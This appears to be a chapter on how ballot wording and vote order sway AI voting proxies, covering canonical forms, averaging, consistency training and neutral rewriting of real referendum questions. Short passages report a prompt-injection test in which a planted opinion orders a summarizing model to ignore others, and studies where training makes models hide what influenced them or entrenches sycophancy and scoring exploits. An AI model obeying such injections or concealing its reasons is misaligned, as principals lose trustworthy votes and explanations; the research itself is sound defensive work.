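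Voting in sequence doesn't always help. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* notes that a majority can prefer the result of simultaneous voting, and that the result of sequential voting can depend on which proposal comes first. It also describes contingent ballots, on which a voter says whether she would want the garage if the price rise passed and whether she would want it if the price rise failed. Three proposals in a fixed order need seven questions, which is a lot for a person to answer but easy for a proxy.

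### Majority cycles and agenda setting

Whoever sets the order of votes can sometimes choose the winner, even if every proxy represents its principal perfectly. Suppose a council must decide what to build on an empty plot, and its members form three blocs of equal size.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Park | Library | Housing |
| 2 | Library | Housing | Park |
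| 3 | Housing | Park | Library |

Two of the three blocs prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to housing, and two prefer housing to the park. Each bloc ranks the options consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella trace this paradox to Condorcet's work of 1785.

The chair picks two options for a first vote, and the winner then faces the third.

| First vote | Option held back | Winner if blocs vote for what they prefer at each stage | Winner if blocs look ahead |
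|---|---|---|---|
| Park or library | Housing | Housing | Library |
| Library or housing | Park | Park | Housing |
| Park or housing | Library | Library | Park |

If each bloc just votes for the option it prefers at each stage, the option that the chair holds back always wins. Blocs that look ahead will vote differently. In the first row, bloc 1 can see that the park would lose to housing, which is bloc 1's last choice, while the library would beat housing. It should therefore vote for the library over the park. If housing were not coming up later, it should vote for the park. A proxy therefore needs to know the rest of the agenda before it votes.

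Looking ahead changes the winner in every row, but the chair can still get any of the three results by picking the right row.

Brams and colleagues describe a likely real voting cycle from 1846, when the U.S. House of Representatives considered $2 million to help President Polk negotiate a territorial settlement with Mexico. The Wilmot Proviso would have banned slavery in any land acquired. The political scientist William Riker reconstructed the preferences of 172 members. By his figures, the money with the proviso beat the money without it by 93 to 79, the money without it beat doing nothing by 129½ to 42½, and doing nothing beat the money with the proviso by 107 to 65. (The halves come from dividing groups whose second choices were unclear.) Riker had to infer most of these preferences, so the cycle is plausible but not a recorded fact.

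An invariance test can't remove the chair's power to change the result through the order of voting, because the votes in such a case contain no errors. When blocs vote for what they prefer at each stage, an option that would beat every other head-to-head wins in any order, so the chair can change the result only if majority preferences form a cycle. An organisation whose proxies hold full rankings could check for cycles before anyone sets the agenda.

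### Values, forecasts and votes

A proxy should value each complete result the same however the ballot groups or orders the votes, as long as the legal effects and the information are the same. It should base its vote on both these values and its forecast of what will pass. That forecast can change when the proxy learns an earlier result, sees new evidence about other voters or finds out what comes later on the agenda.

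A developer can make this testable by having the proxy write down its values and forecasts before it votes. If splitting the city's measure changes the vote because the proxy now gives the buses only a 30% chance of passing, the change may be right. If the value it assigns to the charge alone rises from −2 to 1 just because the charge now has its own question, the proxy has made an error. The tester can also state the same forecast in every version, such as a 50% chance that the buses pass, so that a shift in the forecast can't explain a changed vote.

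*Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) models an order effect that a proxy should not have. Voters see projects one at a time and approve a project only if it is acceptable and better than everything they have seen so far. Suppose two voters prefer project *a*, three prefer project *b*, and all five find both acceptable. If everyone sees their favourite first, *b* wins by three approvals to two. If everyone sees *a* first, *a* wins by five to three. The voters have not learned the result of an earlier vote that could justify the change, so a proxy that behaved like this would be making the same kind of mistake as a model that favours an answer because of its position on the page.

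### Single-subject rules

Many American states limit bundling with a single-subject rule, under which a bill or ballot measure may deal with only one subject. Briffault, in *The Single-Subject Rule*, counts 43 state constitutions with some version of the rule and cites a study that found it at issue in 102 cases in 2016. According to Marshfield's *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* (2026), citizens can propose laws for a public vote in 24 states, and 18 of these apply a single-subject rule to such initiatives.

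Courts say the rule protects voters from confusion and from two kinds of bundle, logrolling and riding. Logrolling combines proposals that would each fail alone into a package that passes. Riding attaches an unpopular proposal to a popular one. Marshfield studied 63 debates at state constitutional conventions and argues that the rule originally had narrower aims, mainly to stop legislators trading votes on laws that benefited particular towns or companies.

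The word "subject" gives judges little guidance. Depending on how broadly they define it, they can find one subject in any two provisions or several in almost any single provision. A Montana court pointed out that an initiative to "improve Montana's government" could rewrite nearly the whole state constitution under one subject. In March 2006, Florida's supreme court struck down a measure that created a redistricting commission and required single-member districts. On the same day, it upheld a measure that banned both same-sex marriage and similar civil unions. A Georgia court struck down a very similar marriage measure, but a higher court later reversed it.

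Hasen and Matsusaka (2010), in *Some Skepticism About the "Separable Preferences" Approach to the Single Subject Rule*, summarise their study of more than 700 votes by appellate judges in five states between 1997 and 2006. They used each judge's party to estimate whether the judge would like the policy. In states that enforced the single-subject rule aggressively, judges upheld 83% of the initiatives they were likely to agree with and 42% of the others. In states with more restrained enforcement, party made little difference. Judges were also much more likely to find a violation when survey respondents counted many subjects in a measure. Briffault told CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a single-subject rule* (2024) that courts are usually lenient towards legislatures, with exceptions on issues such as guns and abortion.

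The legal scholars Robert Cooter and Michael Gilbert proposed a clearer standard based on separable preferences. If most voters could decide on one provision without knowing whether the other passes, the two should not share a measure. If most residents thought like the city principal, the charge and the buses could stay together. Courts would rely mainly on polls to learn what voters think, and Hasen and Matsusaka object that pollsters can manipulate the answers through wording. Polling proxies instead would be cheap but would not remove that problem.

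Hasen and Matsusaka also object that some logrolls are good for the public. In their example, three voters consider two projects.

| | Project A | Project B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | −1 | 99 |
| Voter 2 | −1 | 100 | 99 |
| Voter 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each project fails 2–1 alone, but the package passes 2–1 and produces a total gain of 196. All three voters have separable preferences, so Cooter and Gilbert's standard would forbid the package. But if each 100 were 1.5, the package would still pass 2–1 and produce a total loss of 1. In both cases, a proxy for voter 1 should vote yes on the package, yes on project A and no on project B. No test of the proxy can show whether the author should have been allowed to combine the projects.

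Marshfield would have courts review general policy initiatives leniently and, if they object to a measure, divide it into separate questions instead of striking it down. Dividing a measure works well if voters' preferences on the parts are separable. The city principal could easily vote yes on the bundle, but would have to guess whether the buses will pass if it were divided.

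## Canonical forms and averaging: invariance by construction

An invariance test can reveal that a proxy's vote depends on wording, but it doesn't make the proxy less sensitive. A developer can instead try to build a proxy that cannot vote differently on equivalent ballots. One way is to convert equivalent ballots into the same text before the proxy reads them. Another is to run the proxy on many versions of a ballot and average the results.

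### What a canonicalizer must do

Write *x* ~ *y* if ballots *x* and *y* are equivalent, in whichever sense the developer has chosen. A canonicalizer is then a function *c* such that

*c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*) if and only if *x* ~ *y*

Suppose the proxy reads only *c*(*x*) and the evidence *e* about its principal, and votes yes with probability *f*(*c*(*x*), *e*). The proof that it treats equivalent ballots alike takes two lines:

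1. If *x* ~ *y*, then *c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*).
2. Therefore *f*(*c*(*x*), *e*) = *f*(*c*(*y*), *e*).

If the proxy can also look at the original ballot, perhaps to check a detail, the author's wording can influence it again and the proof of invariance fails.

The proof also covers only the probability of a yes vote, so sampling noise can still produce different votes on the same canonical text. The developer can prevent this by storing the principal's vote for each canonical text and reusing it for equivalent ballots until the evidence about her changes.

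A canonicalizer can fail in two ways. It can *split* equivalent ballots by giving them different outputs, so their wording can still affect the vote. It can also *merge* ballots with different meanings. For example, it might rewrite a ballot on a $5 charge to enter the city centre and a ballot on a $5 charge to drive within it as the same question, "Shall the city charge drivers $5 in the centre?" The proxy would then have to vote the same way on both.

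Merging is harder to notice because it never causes a flip. A canonicalizer that turned every ballot into a blank page would make any proxy pass every paraphrase test. A tester can catch merging by raising the charge on the ballot to $500 and checking that the canonical text changes too.

Even a perfect canonicalizer does not guarantee a correct vote, because the canonical text has its own wording. If it always uses "charge" and never "fee", a proxy that reacts badly to "charge" will vote no however the author phrased the question. The canonicalizer's designer can then influence votes through wording, instead of the ballot's author. That is probably an improvement, since the designer has to choose the rules before seeing the ballot.

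### Truth tables and decision diagrams

Exact canonicalizers exist for propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". Suppose one ballot would require market vendors to pass an inspection. Another would require them to pass an inspection and also to either pass an inspection or pay a fee. If *p* means "the vendor passes an inspection" and *q* means "the vendor pays a fee", the first requirement is *p* and the second is "*p* and (*p* or *q*)".

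| *p* | *q* | Meets "*p*"? | Meets "*p* and (*p* or *q*)"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | Yes |
| True | False | Yes | Yes |
| False | True | No | No |
| False | False | No | No |

The last two columns match, so the requirements are equivalent and the fee makes no difference. Two formulas about the same list of basic statements are equivalent exactly when their truth tables match, so the table is a canonical form. The drawback is its size, since a table for *n* basic statements has 2ⁿ rows, or about a million for 20 statements and a trillion for 40.

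An ordered decision diagram is often much smaller. It branches on whether each basic statement is true, taking the statements one at a time in a fixed order. A program then merges identical branches and removes branch points that don't affect the result. For a given order, equivalent formulas always produce the same diagram. Both vendor requirements reduce to a diagram with one branch point, which is whether the vendor passed the inspection.

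The order in which the diagram tests conditions can greatly affect its size. Suppose a vendor may trade if she meets both conditions in at least one of ten pairs. The diagram has 22 nodes if it tests the two conditions of each pair together, but 2,048 if it tests the first condition of every pair before any second condition. Some formulas need exponentially large diagrams in every order. Few ballots contain enough conditions for this to matter, so translating the ballot into a formula correctly will usually be the harder job.

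Many rules also need words like "every" and "some", as in "every landlord must register some address". First-order logic can express these, but no program can compute a canonical form for every first-order formula. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every such formula, whether it is true in all circumstances. A program that computed canonical forms could do this by comparing a formula's canonical form with that of "*p* or not *p*", which is always true. The two would match only if the formula was also always true.

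A program can still handle the formulas in most actual ballots. But until somebody adds the contents of section 12, it will not infer that repealing that section would let shops open on Sundays.

### LGMT's normal form

Zhou and colleagues, whose LGMT system generates test variants from the laws of logic, also describe a way to rewrite any first-order formula into a standard layout. In outline, the procedure:

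1. replaces "if A then B" with "not A, or B";
2. moves each "not" inward until it applies only to a basic statement;
3. moves "every" and "some" to the front, renaming variables that clash;
4. removes unnecessary brackets and sorts the parts of each "and" or "or" into a fixed order;
5. sorts neighbouring "every"s, and neighbouring "some"s, into a fixed order.

"If a vendor sells food, she needs a permit" and "if a vendor doesn't need a permit, she doesn't sell food" both become "she doesn't sell food, or she needs a permit", with the two parts ordered by the sorting rule.

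Zhou and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops. They give each formula six counts, such as the number of "if"s left and the number of misplaced "not"s, and show that every step lowers the first count it changes. They also prove that each formula has only one final result, apart from variable names.

The result is not a canonical form for equivalence. The theorem shows that no formula has two results, but a canonicalizer must also give equivalent formulas the same result. The vendor requirements, *p* and "*p* and (*p* or *q*)", are equivalent but have different normal forms. Neither contains an "if", a "not" or an "every", so the procedure can only sort them, and both are already in normal form.

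The missing rule is the law of absorption, which reduces "*p* and (*p* or *q*)" to *p*. LGMT uses it to generate variants but leaves it out of the normal form. The normal form also omits the distributive law, so "*p* and (*q* or *r*)" and "(*p* and *q*) or (*p* and *r*)" stay different too. Such gaps could matter for a proxy, since applying the distributive law changed the models' answers in 29.67% of LGMT's test pairs. Zhou and colleagues claim completeness only for reaching their normal form. Adding rules would close particular gaps, but by Church and Turing's result, no set of rules that always stops can close all of them.

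Every step of the procedure still yields a logically equivalent formula, so ballots with different meanings never end up with the same form. Equivalent ballots can end up with different forms, but for a voting proxy that mistake is safer than treating different ballots as the same.

### A canonical form for probabilities

A canonicalizer with a much narrower job can work very well. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested one that handles only chances of success and failure. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions such as whether to start a treatment or make an investment. One version of each scenario gave the chance of a good outcome, such as 60%, and another gave the chance of not getting it, in this case 40%. Seven models had to recommend yes or no, or answer "uncertain".

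The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.41% of cases, but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. Most often, it was uncertain when the text described success and no when the text described failure. A proxy that abstains when uncertain would then abstain on one wording and vote no on the other. An author could therefore change the result without turning any yes into a no, and a test that counted only switches between yes and no would miss this.

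Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on three of the models, using 32 scenarios reworded to sound like ordinary conversation. One was an instruction to work out both probabilities and base the recommendation on them. The other was a canonical form that stated both probabilities.

| What the model read | Different recommendations for success and failure versions |
|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.20% |
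| An instruction to rely on the underlying probabilities | 22.83% |
| Both probabilities in a common format | 6.68% |

Repeated runs of the same conversational text disagreed in 7.12% of cases, so the canonical form left about as much disagreement as sampling noise alone would cause. The two-line proof predicts this result when both versions are converted to nearly the same text. Telling the model to ignore the framing was much less effective than removing it.

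Most ballots won't be this easy. A program can calculate a 40% chance of failure from a 60% chance of success by subtraction, but no such formula turns "death tax" into "estate tax". Zhang and colleagues also couldn't measure whether the advice got better, because most of their scenarios had no correct answer.

### Averaging over every order

If a developer can list all the equivalent versions of a ballot, the proxy can estimate the principal's choice on each version and average the estimates instead of using a canonical form. The list is the same whichever version the author submits, so the average is too.

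The order of options is the clearest case. With *n* options there are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 orders, and the averaged estimate for an option is

(1 / *n*!) × (the sum of its estimates over all *n*! orders)

Changing the order on the ballot only rearranges the terms of the sum. For example, a proxy might give a 60% chance that its principal prefers a park to a library when the park comes first, and 44% when it comes second. The average is 52% whichever order the ballot uses. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how framing affects models' decisions, took a similar precaution. It added a copy of each of its 24,070 two-option problems with the labels swapped, for a total of 48,140.

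Averaging probabilities keeps more information than averaging votes. If the proxy reported only its choice in each order, the park and the library would tie with one vote each.

Sorting the options alphabetically would also make the result independent of the author's order, and it takes only one run. But a model that favours the top of a list would then favour Adams Park over Young Library on every ballot. Averaging over all orders puts each option in every position equally often, so no option benefits from its place on the list.

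Running every order of a long list is impractical, but a balanced design needs far fewer runs. If a model's bias just adds a fixed amount to an option's estimate for each position, ten rotations of a ten-option list cancel it exactly. If the option listed just before also has a fixed effect, the design must balance neighbours too. Four orders are enough for four options:

| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
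|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each option appears once in every position and once immediately after each of the others. Similar designs exist for every even number of options, so ten options need only ten orders. An odd number may need twice as many orders as options. The developer should assign the letters by a fixed rule, such as sorting the options alphabetically. If A meant the first option on the ballot, the ballot author's order would determine which orders the proxy is given, and any effect that the design does not balance could let the author's order influence the vote.

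All of this assumes exact estimates. If they vary from run to run, the proxy has to evaluate each order several times or accept some noise in the average.

### Averaging over paraphrases

Nobody can list every wording of a ballot, so a proxy can only average over a sample. If changes of wording typically move its estimate by 10 percentage points, an average over 25 independent paraphrases will typically be off by 10/√25 = 2 points. Averaging is also less sensitive to bad paraphrases than testing is. If one of the 25 paraphrases changes the question, it can move the average by at most 4 points, but in an invariance test it could cause a false alarm.

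The extra runs would be wasted on many ballots, because averaging can only help when the model's answer changes between paraphrases. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70–85% of questions on average.

A more serious problem is that the paraphrases start from the author's text and tend to keep its vocabulary. Suppose a proxy gives a 40% chance of a yes when a ballot says "charge" and 60% when it says "fee". A paraphrasing program keeps the author's noun 80% of the time and switches to the other 20% of the time. The averages are then

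- 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44% if the author wrote "charge";
- 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% if the author wrote "fee".

The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, but the author's choice of noun still decides the vote, and more paraphrases from the same program won't change that. The developer would need a program that picks each noun equally often whatever the author wrote, and building one requires knowing beforehand which words matter.

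Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the versions share, such as a lean towards yes on every wording. Including a negated version helps with this bias. Suppose the correct estimate for yes is 45%, but the model adds 10 points to any yes. It reports 55% for the original ballot question and 65% for its negation, instead of 45% and 55%. A 65% chance of a yes to the negation means a 35% chance of a yes to the original, and the average of 55% and 35% is the correct 45%. This works only if the model understands negation and leans towards yes equally on both versions.

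### Prompting a model to consider another framing

An approach that takes less compute is to show the model one alternative framing and have it revise its answer. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) does this with four model calls per question. The model gives a first answer, rewrites the question in the opposite framing, uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly, and then revises its answer. This resembles what Bermúdez's defense of framing would require of a proxy, since the model considers both descriptions before giving its final answer.

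Lim and colleagues tested DeFrame on social stereotypes. In one benchmark, a short story mentions two people from different groups but doesn't say, for instance, which one behaved badly, so the correct answer is "unknown". Some questions ask about a bad trait and others about a neutral or good one. They measured how biased the answers were under each framing and took the difference. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced this difference by 92% on average and the overall bias by 93%.

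The gains were uneven. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference between framings fell from 12.3 points to 0.2 on questions about disability, but only from 3.9 to 2.5 on questions about gender. In a separate test that counted harmful answers, the difference fell from 3.1 to 1.7.

The results are hard to apply to votes for two reasons. The measure compares average bias, which can hide opposite changes in individual answers. A model could also get a perfect score on the stereotype questions by always answering "unknown", but a voting proxy that always abstained would be useless despite being equally consistent.

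Other prompts have made models more sensitive to framing. Hwang and colleagues retold decisions about medical triage, court cases and moral dilemmas, keeping the facts but stressing different values, short-term or long-term effects, or vivid detail. The models changed 28.6% of their decisions on average. Plain paraphrases changed roughly 18% in the three small models they studied most closely, so framing had little to do with much of this instability. Existing remedies that added instructions or adjusted the model's internal activity increased the sensitivity, but their own method, which changes the model's internal representations more selectively, reduced it.

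### Training a model to be consistent

Consistency training changes the model itself, so that it gives similar answers to related prompts without extra runs on every ballot. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They had the model answer multiple-choice questions, then trained it to give the same responses when the user said they liked a wrong answer. A second method trained the model's internal activity, rather than its response, to match across the two versions of each question. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally in models including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

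The approach depends on the model behaving well on the clean version, as Irpan and colleagues acknowledge. With ballots, it is often unclear which version is clean, since neither "fee" nor "charge" is obviously the neutral word. A developer with a good canonicalizer could use its output as the clean version and train the model to treat any wording as it treats the canonical one.

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, build the averaging into the model through training, so they don't have to choose a clean version of each prompt. The model answers 4 to 15 variants of each prompt. If more than half of the answers agree, training pushes the remaining variants towards the majority answer; otherwise it skips the question. On 11 datasets, agreement between variants rose by 11.62% on average and a standard accuracy score by 8.94%. An older method that pulls all variants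 towards their plain average left agreement slightly lower than before. The improvement doesn't always carry over to new material, but training on one dataset and testing on another still raised agreement in 64 of 80 combinations.

Training a model to reproduce a whole response can also teach it to hide what influenced its answer. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that models trained this way mentioned a misleading cue less often, even when the cue had changed their answer. This would be a serious fault in a proxy that sends its principal the reasons for each vote, as Fulay and colleagues propose, because the principal could no longer tell from those reasons that the ballot's wording had swayed the vote.

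Imran and colleagues match only how often the model gives a certain answer across versions of a question. If a model picks the suggested option in 40% of runs with the cue and 5% without it, their method rewards answers that bring the 40% closer to 5%, without constraining the model's explanations. When every version contains a cue, the method can instead pull them all towards their average, which suits ballots. On kinds of cue that were not in the training data, it reduced the cue's influence as much as the standard method in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT OSS 20B, it reduced the average influence of these cues, while the standard method did not. It needed 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for the standard method, but it sampled 128 answers to each of two versions of every question, or 16,384 in all.

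None of these methods comes with a proof like the canonicalizer's, because a trained model still takes the author's words as input and may react to a phrase that was not in its training data. Training for agreement can also strengthen a shared bias. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models specific faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training across 602 runs. Exploiting flaws in a scoring system became less common in 63% of the relevant runs, while sycophancy did so in only 25%.

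Their explanation is that a sycophantic model agrees with the user in nearly every version of a prompt, so training it to answer every version the same way reinforces the sycophancy but tends to remove faults that appear only under some wordings. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama models without instruction training. The increase was close to zero in the instruction-trained versions, which are more like the models a proxy would use.

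The same thing could happen with a model that leans towards yes. If it wrongly predicts yes on seven of ten wordings of a ballot, majority training will teach it to predict yes on the other three. Its flip rate will fall to zero while its error rate on that ballot rises from 70% to 100%.

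## Rewriting real ballots in neutral wording

Ballot measures rarely come with a logical formula, so a canonicalizer will usually be a person or a language model following written rules. They can't guarantee that equivalent ballots end up with identical texts, but they can come close if they work from the measure's legal text, which stays the same however a ballot author describes it.

### A seven-step procedure

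1. Find the operative text, meaning the words that would become law or enter the organisation's rules.
2. State the present rule and the rule if the measure passes.
3. List who would have to do what, by when and at what cost.
4. Remove advocacy, and endorsements that nobody can verify.
5. State what a yes and a no would each do.
6. Mark which parts depend on each other.
7. Link every line to the passage it comes from.

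The lines should follow a fixed order, such as duties on the public, then duties on the government, then money. If they followed the measure's own section order, its author could still decide what the proxy reads first.

The links in step 7 are for the principal and for anyone who checks the rewrite, not for the proxy.

Step 4 needs some care because a real endorsement can be useful evidence. California prints the names of supporters and opponents on the ballot label. The label in the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 4* (2026) lists the League of Women Voters in favour and the California Taxpayers Association against. A principal who trusts one of these groups might want her proxy to know its position. The rewriter can keep such names in a separate list that covers both sides and comes from an official record. This list would exclude the claim about unnamed asset managers that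 Hall added to the Disney proposal.

### The city ballot before and after

Suppose the measure on driving charges and buses reaches voters in this form:

> Shall the city follow the advice of leading transport experts and tackle gridlock with a modest $5 charge for driving into the centre, while investing in the buses our residents deserve?

The rewriter ignores this question at first. It reads the measure, the current city code, the budget and the finance office's estimate, all invented for this example, and writes the following.

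| | Neutral version | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Driving into the centre is free. The city spends $40 million a year on buses. | City code, section 8; current budget |
| If yes: drivers | From January 1, 2028, drivers must pay $5 for each day they enter the centre. Drivers with a disability permit are exempt. | Measure, sections 1 and 4 |
| If yes: the city | From the same date, the city must spend at least $52 million a year on buses. | Measure, section 2 |
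| If yes: money | The city may use the charge only for buses. It expects to raise $9 million a year, so $3 million a year of the extra spending must come from elsewhere. | Measure, section 3; finance office |
| If no | Driving into the centre stays free, and the measure requires no extra bus spending. | City code, section 8 |
| Linked parts | Voters accept or reject both parts together. The charge pays for most of the extra bus spending. | Measure, section 3; finance office |
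| Question | Should the city adopt this measure? Answers: "Adopt the measure" or "Keep the present rules". | Ballot |

The rewriter removes "modest" and "deserve" because they express opinions, and the reference to experts because it doesn't name them. "Tackle gridlock" is a harder case because the principal may care a lot about traffic, but the rewriter removes it too, since it is a forecast that nothing in the measure or the other documents supports. If the city had published a traffic study, the rewriter could add the study's estimate with a link. Without one, the proxy can still use whatever it knows about driving charges in other cities.

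The rewrite also adds facts that the original question left out, such as that the charge would fall $3 million a year short of covering the new bus spending. That shortfall could decide the vote of a principal who worries about the budget.

An opponent of the plan might have asked, "Shall the city punish commuters with a new $5 tax to bail out its failing buses?" The rewriter should produce nearly the same table from this wording, since it takes the facts from the same documents. If it stores each rewrite and reuses it whenever the operative text, supporting documents and meaning of "yes" are the same, the proxy will read exactly the same table for both wordings.

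The procedure has much less information to use when a ballot has no operative text. For example, a DAO might ask its members whether it should "prioritise growth" without saying what a yes vote would do. The rewriter should then state that the vote would change no rule and leave the details undecided. It should not guess what the author meant, because the proxy would then be voting on that guess.

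### How the UK tests referendum questions

Officials in the United Kingdom already do much of this for human voters. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires the Electoral Commission, an independent body, to consider the wording of a proposed referendum question and publish its views on whether voters can understand it.

The Electoral Commission's *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010) explains how the Commission assesses a referendum question. The question should be easy to understand, to the point and unambiguous. It should not mislead voters or encourage them to favour one answer. The Commission has researchers test the draft question with members of the public in interviews and focus groups, and asks campaigners and plain-language experts for comments.

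The Welsh Assembly could already make laws on some matters in 20 subject areas, such as health and education, but needed the UK Parliament's agreement to gain power over others. A yes vote would remove the need for that agreement. The government's draft called these areas "devolved areas", which some people took to mean deprived areas. Others thought the vote was about independence or new taxes. A few of them had answered no for that reason but said they would have answered yes if they had understood how limited the proposal was. A confusing text can therefore reverse someone's vote even if it doesn't favour either side.

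The Commission's redraft is laid out much like the city table. Before the question, it describes what happens now and what will happen if most people vote yes or if most vote no. The Commission listed the example subjects alphabetically for neutrality. It also included a statement that the Assembly cannot make laws on defence, tax or welfare benefits whatever the result. A ballot rewriter could include a similar statement whenever readers are likely to think a measure does more than it does. The Commission had no time to test some of its new phrases on the public.

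The Scottish Government proposed that the independence referendum ask "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes how Ipsos tested this question for the Electoral Commission in late 2012 by interviewing 203 people and holding ten focus groups with 62 people in total. Participants found the question clear and could answer it as they intended, but many, including supporters of independence, thought "Do you agree" might lead people towards a yes. They expected this to affect only voters who were very undecided or easily led. Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", which became the ballot question.

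The new wording didn't settle what independence would involve. The Scottish Government's *'Your Scotland, Your Referendum'* (2012) reports that people who found the original question unclear asked about defence, the currency, membership of the European Union and the Queen's role. Nicola McEwen, in *A Question of Fairness?*, argues that no question could have removed this ambiguity, since the answers depended on negotiations after the vote. A rewriter should list such matters as undecided, even if it predicts a particular outcome.

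For the 2016 referendum on EU membership, the government's bill proposed the question "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. The Electoral Commission (2015) had researchers test this in five focus groups, 24 in-depth interviews and 65 shorter ones. People understood the question, but some thought it biased because it mentioned only one option and made "yes" the vote for the status quo. The Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and replacing yes and no with "Remain" and "Leave" answers.

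The Commission worried that people who thought the original question unfair might not accept the result, particularly if the vote was to remain, though it did not itself consider the question significantly leading. The risk of a disputed result is a good reason to change a question for millions of human voters, but it is weaker evidence that the wording would have changed their votes.

The interviews and focus groups were designed to find out what people understood and how the wording struck them, and could not measure its effect on the result. The polling firm ICM estimated that a "yes" wording could be worth up to four points, according to a news story archived by News Sniffer. Leave won by just under four points, so an effect of that size could have mattered. With a proxy, a tester can easily measure the effect of wording by running the proxy many times on both versions of a question.

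### A disputed ballot summary in Florida

Florida's state legislators can write the title and summary for a constitutional amendment they propose, and voters can challenge the wording in court. In August 2026, Judge David Frank ordered the state to rewrite its description of Amendment 3, a plan to cut property taxes. WPTV's *Florida judge orders rewrite of Amendment 3 ballot language* reports that he compared the title, "Save Our Homes From Excessive Property Taxes", to a political slogan. "Save Our Homes" was also misleading, because Floridians already use that name for a cap on how fast the taxable value of a main home can rise, and the amendment wouldn't change that cap.

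The judge also compared the summary with the amendment. The table lists some of the differences he found. The last row comes from CBS News' *Florida property tax ballot measure to be rewritten*.

| What the summary told voters | What the amendment would do |
|---|---|
| The first $250,000 of a main home's value is exempt from 2027. | The exemption is $150,000 in 2027 and $250,000 in 2028. |
| There is a schedule for ending non-school property taxes on main homes. | Cities and counties may raise the exemption up to a home's full value but don't have to. |
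| The amendment protects small businesses. | It slows increases in taxable value for all property other than main homes, including second homes and large commercial sites. |
| It ensures funding for core services. | It guarantees no minimum level of funding. |
| Nothing about limits on how local governments spend the tax. | Cities and counties may spend it only on a list of approved purposes. |

A rewriter must avoid errors like these: a wrong date, an option described as a requirement, a broad rule described as a narrow one, a promise with no rule behind it, and an omission. Frank could identify all of them without deciding whether the tax cut was a good idea, and someone checking a rewrite for a proxy could do the same.

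### Rewriting by language models

In the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero tested a model rewriter on a related task. In an earlier British experiment, small groups wrote down their opinions on policy questions, and a language model then wrote a statement of each group's view. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion in each group with an attack, such as an order to ignore everyone else's views, and measured how often this changed the position of the group's statement (agree, disagree or ambiguous).

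One of the defenses resembles canonicalization. A program labels each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous, and GPT-4.1 Nano reduces the person's reasons to a few bullet points. The model that writes the group's statement receives this structured version instead of the original words. Gudiño-Rosero added the defenses one at a time, using the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B to write the statements.

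| Defenses in use | Statements whose position changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A filter that deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| The filter and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| The filter, structured opinions and training to count positions | 20.2% |

Structured opinions account for only 6.1 of the 37.7 points of improvement. Gudiño-Rosero did not test them without the filter, so their effect alone could be larger or smaller.

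Even those 6.1 points are weak evidence that rewriting removes manipulative language, because the filter had already deleted more than 99% of the attacks. Most of the remaining errors probably arose because the model was bad at working out what the majority thought, so the structured format may have helped just by making the opinions easier to count.

The full set of defenses also changed the position of about 15% of the statements when there was no attack. The filter can't have caused this, since it deleted none of the genuine opinions. The remaining possible causes are the rewriting, the training and sampling noise, and the 15% figure doesn't separate their effects. Gudiño-Rosero warns that rewriting can lose nuance, invent reasons the person never gave, and introduce subtle framing.

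Those opinions were short, but a ballot measure can run to many pages. CBS Colorado's *AI prompt aims to help voters understand Colorado's lengthy 2026 ballot* (2026) describes a small trial on a real measure, Amendment 84, which would require identification information with mail ballots. The outlet used a lobbyist's prompt that asks a chatbot to explain a measure in plain English, and ChatGPT's explanation was similar to the official guide's. CBS Colorado notes that one example doesn't show that every answer will be accurate.

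Small error rates add up across the lines of a rewrite, as they do across a set of test variants. If each line has a 2% chance of a serious mistake, about 22% of 12-line rewrites will contain at least one. A check that catches nine in ten of these mistakes would reduce that to about 2%.

As with test variants, the checker must compare each line of the rewrite with its source and also go through the measure to confirm that the rewrite covers every clause. Checking only the lines of the Florida summary would not have revealed that it left out the limits on local spending.

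### What a campaign finance measure is about

A summary can be accurate and still leave out what a reader considers the main point. In October 2026, Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* described asking Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot. Claude gave plenty of useful information but summarized the measure as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was mainly about the influence of big money in politics.

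Marketplace doesn't name the measure, but it is probably Proposition 4. The California Secretary of State's voter guide, *Repeals Prohibition Against Public Funding of Election Campaigns*, contains three more descriptions.

| Who describes it | What the measure is mainly about |
|---|---|
| Attorney general | Repealing a ban on public funding of campaigns |
| Claude | Giving candidates more funding choices |
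| Marketplace's reporter | The influence of big money in politics |
| Supporters | Letting qualified candidates compete without wealthy donors |
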